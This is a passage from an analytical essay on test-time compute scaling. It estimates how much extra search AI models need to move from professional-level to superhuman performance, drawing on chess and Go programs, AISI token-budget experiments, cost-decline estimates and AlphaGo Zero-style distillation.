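performance = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

and p is the slope. With a slope of 1, the old trend continues, with 0.5 the gains are half as large, and with 0 there are none.

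The slope and the ceiling both affect the search multiplier. Suppose a model gains 60 Elo points per doubling of compute up to N = 100,000 tokens, where it is 240 points short of the best human. With a slope of 1, it keeps gaining 60 points per doubling, so it needs four more doublings, or 16 times the compute. With a slope of 0.5, it gains 30 points per doubling and needs eight doublings, or 256 times the compute. With a slope of 0.5 and a ceiling of 20, its gains stop at 2 million tokens, where it is still about 110 points short.

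Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that o1 and DeepSeek's R1, another early reasoning model, stopped improving at the limit set by their training. In November 2026 he wrote that laboratories had begun to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects high ceilings where partial progress is easy to recognize, as in mathematics and hacking. He thinks that in many cases there may be no ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times N.

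Outsiders can't easily check his dating, because developers don't publish how much compute their models use per task in training. A model that keeps improving up to 50 million tokens may be extrapolating from shorter tasks, or its developer may have trained it on tasks of that length. Ruiloba Portilla's growing budgets fit either explanation.

### One model at several budgets

AISI avoided the main weakness of Ruiloba Portilla's comparison by giving the same models more and more tokens on the same tasks.

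| Tasks | Tokens per task | Result of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow hacking tasks | at least 10 million, up to 50 million | solved about 8% of tasks that no smaller budget had solved |
| Software engineering, two tests | from 1 million to 10 million | performance rose by about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | from 1 million to 5 million | performance rose by about 22% |
| *The Last Ones*, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours | at least 30 million | models completed it for the first time |
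| HealthBench | beyond the usual budget | no improvement |

On the narrow hacking tasks, the latest models kept improving past 100 million tokens. AISI reports that on Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not.

The researchers let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam. If a question counts as solved once one answer is right, some of the gains may come from repeated guessing instead of better reasoning. This matters less on hacking tasks, because an agent can usually tell whether it has broken in.

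AISI also estimated the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. Using 20 times as many tokens therefore made the tasks 7 times as long, or about 1.6 times as long per doubling on average.

In Hilton's model, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, so a sevenfold increase in length equals 338 Elo points, or 78 per doubling of tokens. That is close to AlphaZero's 80 in chess, but the comparison is loose. An agent that runs out of tokens partway through a 14-hour task has nothing to submit, while a chess program has a legal move after a single evaluation and uses search only to improve it.

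Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this objection in general terms. Humans also need twice the hours to do twice the work, but the extra hours don't make them more capable. Redwood Research expects a language model's compute use to rise with task length in much the same way until the model reaches the limit of its ability, after which more compute stops helping.

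AISI's data suggest that much of the extra compute goes into finishing longer tasks. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the fewest tokens used in any successful attempt at a task rose with the time the task would take a human. AISI fits a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task ten times as long would need 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Its rounded examples rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week.

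A search multiplier should count only the compute that improves results on a fixed task, so AISI's curves probably overstate what search adds. But they are strong evidence against a general plateau at ordinary budgets. They also show that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, as Tillman's account predicts, although training on longer tasks would have the same effect. Newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

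### Sixty-eight open problems

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because nobody knows whether a solution is within reach. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents Epoch AI's set of 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them, and each has a formal statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. AI systems must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget.

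Attempts with the fixed budget solved 2 of the 68 problems. All attempts together reportedly solved 5, so the additional attempts solved three more. Converting the odds of success to an Elo-like scale gives a gain of 167 points. That is 50 points per doubling of compute if the additional attempts used ten times as much, or 25 if they used a hundred times as much. With so few solutions, one more or one fewer would change the result considerably. If different models contributed to the total, it also doesn't show how much a single model improves with more compute.

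These numbers may already be out of date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported in December that AI systems, or humans with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it while working with the language model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the Lean proof has 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers.

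No context window in AISI's tests could hold a proof of that length. But once a proof checker has accepted an intermediate result, a model can use that result without rereading its proof. The checker also prevents an early mistake from spoiling later work. This makes mathematics unusually well suited to large amounts of test-time compute, so success there is weak evidence about fields without such a check.

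### Should developers publish a curve instead of a score?

Noam Brown argued in 2026 that a model's ability should be shown as a curve against test-time compute. In his interview in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he objects to the usual table, which gives one score per test. A single score is informative if a model soon stops improving with more compute. But Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of another interview, reports that modern models can keep improving for weeks or months of thinking. A developer can therefore raise a model's score just by using more compute. The newsletter Signal to Noise reports that Brown attributed Gemini 3 Deep Think's 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles, partly to the system's compute budget.

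METR (2026) also considers a score at fixed spending unsatisfactory if results keep improving at high budgets, and proposes reporting the return on additional spending instead. If a score rises linearly with the logarithm of spending, the return is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in spending. If the relationship is a power law, the return is the elasticity, the percentage by which the result grows when spending grows by 1%. AISI's increase from 2 to 14 hours corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.65.

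Researchers could easily read the search multiplier off a published curve if they had results from professionals and the best humans on the same tasks, but most tests of language models lack these. If a model matches a good professional with 1 million tokens and the best human with 40 million, the multiplier is 40. If the curve flattens below the best human, there is no multiplier. A newer model that reaches every level with a tenth of the compute still has a multiplier of 40. The multiplier falls only if the curve becomes steeper between the two human levels.

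Cost is the main obstacle to testing this. Brown points out that an accurate test may require dozens of queries on each of hundreds of problems. At $1 million per query, 24 queries on each of 200 problems would cost $4.8 billion. AISI is therefore trying to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget beyond which more spending doesn't help a model solve harder tasks.

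Such predictions are risky if the curve bends beyond the low-compute runs, as the network's learning curve did in Caballero and colleagues' addition experiments. Tillman's N is an obvious place to look for a bend, but only developers know where it is. If they marked it on a published curve, others could see how much of the improvement came from beyond the range of training, and whether the gains there were already shrinking.

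## What do these multipliers imply for forecasts of superhuman AI?

If superhuman work takes 1,000 times as much compute as human-level work, the first systems that can do it will be expensive, and their developers will be able to run few of them at once. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, contrasts this with progress that comes mainly from larger training runs. Training a model takes so many chips that the same chips can then run a vast number of copies of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put that number in the millions. If the copies cost much less than human workers, the developer can sell their work at a profit, buy more chips and run still more copies.

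Costly search would weaken this loop at the start. Ord thinks there might even be a period in which human-level systems exist but cost more than the people they could replace. Safety researchers could then study these systems, and politicians could see them at work, before the systems had much effect on the economy.

### What a multiplier does to copies and costs

Suppose a developer's chips can run one million copies of a model that does a certain job as well as a good professional. Redwood Research estimates that current frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human on the longest tasks the models can complete half the time. At that rate, a task that takes $1,000 of human labor would cost $30. A search multiplier divides the number of copies and multiplies the cost of each task by the same factor.

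| Search multiplier | Copies at once | Cost per task | Share of the human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | $30 | 3% |
| 10 | 100,000 | $300 | 30% |
| 80, as for KataGo to equal the best human | 12,500 | $2,400 | 240% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $30,000 | 3,000% |
| 10,000, as for Leela to score 90% against the best human | 100 | $300,000 | 30,000% |

In this example, the superhuman system costs less than an ordinary professional as long as the multiplier is below about 33. But the comparison with human wages has limited use, because nobody can hire a human to do superhuman work. A company might pay $30,000 for a chip design that none of its engineers could produce.

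The developer may end up with slower copies instead of fewer. Amodei expects AI systems to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If such a system had to do 1,000 times as much computation in sequence, as in a chain of thought, it would work at 1% to 10% of human speed and take 80 to 800 hours to do a task that takes a person eight. Ord points out that the total work done per day is the same whether the copies are fewer or slower.

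Ord's example probably exaggerates how much test-time compute reduces the number of copies a developer can run. He says that with 100 times the test-time compute, a developer can run only 1% as many copies as it could of a model made equally strong by training. But a more heavily trained model is usually larger, so it also takes more compute to run. Under Ord's rule for exchanging the two kinds of compute, 100 times the test-time compute replaces about 25 times the training compute. A model trained efficiently with 25 times the compute has about five times as many parameters and needs five times as much computation per token. The developer could therefore run about 5% as many copies.

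Redwood Research also disputes that AI is becoming too expensive to replace human labor, because the models' cost as a share of the human cost hasn't increased. If that continues, the first human-level systems will be cheap. But the 3% figure covers tasks that humans can do, so we can't use it to estimate how much more superhuman work would cost. The models also fail half of these tasks, so if 3% is the price of one attempt, each success costs about 6% of the human cost.

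### Does costly search delay superhuman AI?

Search lets developers get a superhuman result sooner at a high price, while those who don't want to pay can wait for a better model. Costly search therefore slows the transition to superhuman AI only in the sense that more time passes between the first demonstration and cheap, widespread use. In chess, Deep Blue's victory came years before ordinary computers were clearly stronger than the world champion.

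An optimist might use this period to prepare. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk about testing AI models, describes how a reasoning model gets better results as people spend more on running it, while the cost of any given level of results falls quickly. Testers might therefore see what a later model will do at an ordinary price by giving today's model 100 times its usual compute.

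However, the preview could miss important abilities. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning lets models perform tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute. A tester could give the old model 100 times the compute, see it fail, and wrongly conclude that the next model will fail too.

The expensive period could also end suddenly if researchers discover a much more efficient method. A method that needs a hundredth of the compute for the same results is worth 6.6 doublings of search, so at 60 Elo points per doubling, everyone who adopts it gains about 400 points at once. AI companies have a strong reason to use their first few expensive systems to look for such methods, so even a small number of copies could have a large effect.

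### How quickly do prices fall?

Ord's argument is about the cost when AI first reaches a given level of ability. Epoch AI replies that this cost may not stay high, because the cost of reaching any given level falls rapidly. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that it has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or roughly 13-fold per year.

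If costs fall by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to offset a search multiplier M is

years = log(M) / log(r)

If costs fall 13-fold per year, a multiplier of 1,000 would take 2.7 years to offset. Superhuman work would then cost what human-level work costs today. The table compares this with two slower rates.

| Search multiplier | Costs fall 13-fold per year | 7-fold per year | 1.5-fold per year |
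|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 years | 1.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 80 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 3.5 years | 17 years |
| 10,000 | 3.6 years | 4.7 years | 23 years |

The 7-fold rate is close to the slowest that Emberson and Roodman found on any of their tests. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the five tests they used: two in mathematics, one in science, one of chess puzzles and one of puzzles from an undisclosed game. For each score, they tracked the cost per question of the cheapest model that could reach it at the time. That cost fell by 39% to 43% per quarter on the two sets of game puzzles, or 7-fold to 9-fold per year. In mathematics it fell by 50% to 52% per quarter, or 16-fold to 19-fold per year.

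The 1.5-fold rate is roughly what better hardware provides on its own. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100, which came out nine years earlier, in 2016. Almost all of the remaining decline must come from better models, better software and lower profit margins. A forecaster who expects the 13-fold rate to continue is relying mainly on these changes rather than on better hardware.

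Price declines varied far more in an older estimate by Epoch AI, from 9-fold to 900-fold per year depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of science questions fell 40-fold per year. That estimate used the price per token, which leaves out how many tokens a model needs. If tokens become 40 times cheaper but the cheaper model writes three times as many per answer, the cost of an answer falls only 13-fold. The newer estimate includes the number of tokens, so it is the better guide to the cost of search.

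Costs also fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Emberson and Roodman put the average decline at 66% per quarter when a model first reaches a level, and at 32% two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those points, costs fall about 35-fold in the first year and 300-fold in two years. Offsetting a multiplier of 1,000 then takes about 2.8 years, almost the same as at a constant rate, but most of the decline comes early. The slowdown matters more for larger multipliers. Offsetting a multiplier of 100,000 would take nearly six years instead of four and a half.

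The most extreme example comes from this early phase. A model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, after a correction for guessing, at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold decline in cost.

These figures are for benchmark questions, and developers may train their models specifically to do well on such tests. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that Epoch's own price data begin only in 2023. Three years is a short record for predicting the next three, particularly for work no AI system can do yet.

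Prices are also an unreliable guide to the number of copies. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level may charge extra until competitors catch up. When that premium disappears, customers pay less, but the same chips can't run more copies. If lower margins accounted for a factor of 10 in a 1,000-fold price decline, the number of copies would rise only 100-fold.

As models become cheaper to run, human-level work gets cheaper too. If superhuman work takes 1,000 times as much compute as human-level work today and every model becomes 1,000 times cheaper to run, the multiplier is still 1,000. A customer could then afford superhuman work but might still choose human-level work for most purposes, because it would cost a thousandth as much.

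### Training the model on the results of its search

Developers can also use search to improve the model itself. In distillation, a model learns to give directly the answers that it, or another system, reached by search. AlphaGo Zero's training repeated this many times. It began with a random network and the rules of Go, then went through the following loop:

1. Two copies of the program played 25,000 games against each other, running 1,600 simulations before each move with the current network as a guide.
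2. For each position, the program recorded how the search had divided its visits among the moves, and which player eventually won.
3. Training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the shares of visits, and its value estimates closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guided the search in the next round of games.

The invented three-move position used earlier to explain tree search also illustrates what the network learns. The network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but after sixteen simulations they had 3, 4 and 9 visits. Training therefore moves the probabilities toward the moves' shares of the visits, which are 0.19, 0.25 and 0.56. A network that learned these perfectly would play C without any search. The next search would also try C in its first simulation instead of its eighth, leaving more time to look further ahead.

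Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, describes the process in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* as packing the first 1,000 simulations into the network, so that the next 1,000 start from a higher level. He doesn't know whether the early gains from search are as steep in each new round. This matters for the search multiplier because if the network already predicts most of what a short search would find, each doubling of search may improve its play less.

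After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. Its longer training run took 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds by Ord's calculation. Ord writes that by then the program had plateaued, because the raw network could no longer get much better at predicting the search.

Distillation brought the raw network to a professional level, but the network still needed search to become superhuman, as KataGo's did. Chess networks that learned from the results of search also haven't been shown to match the world champion without it. The evidence from these games therefore suggests that distillation can reduce the search needed for a given level of play, but not that it can replace search at the superhuman level.

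Distillation also takes a lot of compute. If AlphaGo Zero's games lasted about 200 moves each, the searches in its 40-day run required some nine trillion simulations. A developer can spread this compute over every later use of the network. Distillation therefore makes sense for a job that millions of customers need done, but not for a single unsolved problem, where the model has to find the answer before anyone can train on it.

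Training itself has become much cheaper. Jang says KataGo reduced the compute needed to train a strong Go program by a factor of 40, and he spent about $3,000 on the final training run of his own program. He had a large advantage over AlphaGo Zero's developers because his program could train against KataGo, while they had no strong opponent that had learned the game from scratch.

### Does the loop work for language models?

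Language models could in principle go through the same loop. A developer would have a model reason at length, train a new model to give the resulting answers directly, then repeat the process with the new model. In October 2025, Ord wrote that it was unclear whether this would work, and that no AI company had yet been seen to use it successfully with language models. According to reports he cites, OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. That would be one round of the loop, whereas AlphaGo Zero went through more than a thousand.

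The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models is related to AlphaGo Zero's training but gives much less information about each step. Jang imagines two equally strong Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One program wins 51 games to 49 because of a single good move. Training it on every move from the games it won would include that one useful example among more than 15,000. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because its search suggested an improvement for every position. When a language model solves a problem after 100,000 tokens, the training signal typically shows only that the answer was right, not which tokens led to it.

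This kind of training has also tended to make answers longer. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning lets models do new tasks largely by teaching them to use longer outputs productively. Longer outputs increase the compute used per answer, which distillation is meant to reduce.

The loop also fails if the search gives worse answers than the raw model. Jang explains that this can happen in Go if the programs always resign lost games early. The network then trains on too few finished positions and stops evaluating them accurately. Its errors spread back through the search tree, and the network learns to copy bad moves. One remedy is to forbid resignation in about 10% of training games, so that some continue until the rules determine the winner.

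Proof checkers and software tests can play a similar role in mathematics and programming. For an essay, Ord suggests generating many drafts, editing them and keeping the best ones as training data. But a model would usually have to rate the drafts, and if it rates confident mistakes above careful answers, each round of training will make the mistakes more common. Ord therefore thinks it possible that the loop will produce superhuman systems in several fields, such as mathematics and coding, but not in all.

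If the loop does work, outsiders may be slow to notice, because a company could repeat it internally and release nothing until the end. Forecasts based on the price of public models would then be too late, because the expensive searches would have happened during training.

### Searching only where it matters

The table of copies and costs assumes that every task gets the full search. In his essay for Forethought, Ord points out that a user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard mathematical problem and the normal amount on everything else. A larger model, by contrast, costs more on every task. If a share f of tasks gets M times the usual compute, the average cost rises by a factor of

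1 + f × (M − 1)

If M is 1,000, searching on 1% of tasks multiplies the average compute per task by 11, and searching on 0.1% only doubles it. The developer in the earlier example could then run the equivalent of 91,000 copies in the first case or 500,000 in the second, instead of 1,000.

Identifying the positions that need search is difficult. In Haque's chess endgames, the strong Leela network made a mistake without search in only one position out of 435. A program that could identify such positions in advance and run 1,600 simulations only on them would need fewer than five evaluations per move on average. But a network's confidence is often high even when it is wrong. KataGo's confidence was high for most of each game it lost to its adversary, so a rule that added search only when confidence was low would have missed the danger.

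Ord suggests that search helps most on tasks where a person would need methodical reasoning or a lot of time. These are reasonable signs, but an important decision can look routine. For example, an engineer may choose a file format in a minute and find out a year later that the whole project depended on it.

Selective search also means that high average costs don't protect against misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need good answers to only a few questions, and can afford to spend 100,000 times the usual amount on each. The first superhuman results in a field may come from whoever can pay for one very large search, well before anyone can afford to run a thousand copies of a superhuman system.

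### From board games to other kinds of work

The multipliers of 80 and 10,000 come from games with exact rules, a clear winner and simulations that take almost no time or computation. Most valuable work lacks at least one of these. A drug company that tests a molecule, for instance, may have to wait months for the result, and extra computation doesn't make the cells grow faster.

Jang gives two reasons why AlphaGo's search suits Go better than language. The first is that language has far more options. An empty Go board has 361 legal moves, so the search can return to a promising move many times and count its visits. A program searching over language would almost never generate the same continuation twice. If each word in a twenty-word sentence had ten plausible choices, there would be 10²⁰ possible sentences, and nearly every visit count would be zero or one.

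His other reason is that unfinished work is hard to judge. A Go network learns to judge unfinished games from millions of finished ones, but there is no comparable record for judging a half-finished business plan. Jang expects mathematics to be closer to Go in this respect than a business negotiation is. He doesn't rule out that some form of tree search will eventually work for language models more generally.

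These differences suggest that extra search will often help less outside games, but other kinds of work may leave more room for improvement. A chess program can't do better than perfect play, while a scientist has no such known limit and can also choose a more important question to work on. Large amounts of search could be worth far more than in chess if choosing questions well depends mainly on comparing alternatives carefully, but more search may add almost nothing if it depends on knowledge the model doesn't have.

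The distance from a professional to the best human may also differ between fields, and this alone could greatly change the multiplier. At 60 Elo points per doubling of compute, a gap of 400 points takes about 100 times the compute and a gap of 800 points takes about 10,000 times. Lawyers, managers and scientists have no ratings like those of chess and Go players, which come from thousands of games with clear results. Forecasters who apply a multiplier from games to these professions therefore have to guess both the size of the gap and the gain from each doubling.

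An error in the multiplier has a fairly small effect on the forecast date at which superhuman work becomes affordable. If costs fall 13-fold per year, a multiplier of 10,000 delays that date by only 1.8 years compared with a multiplier of 100. An error about whether performance keeps rising with more search can shift the forecast by much more, because lower prices don't help if a model's performance levels off below that of the best human.
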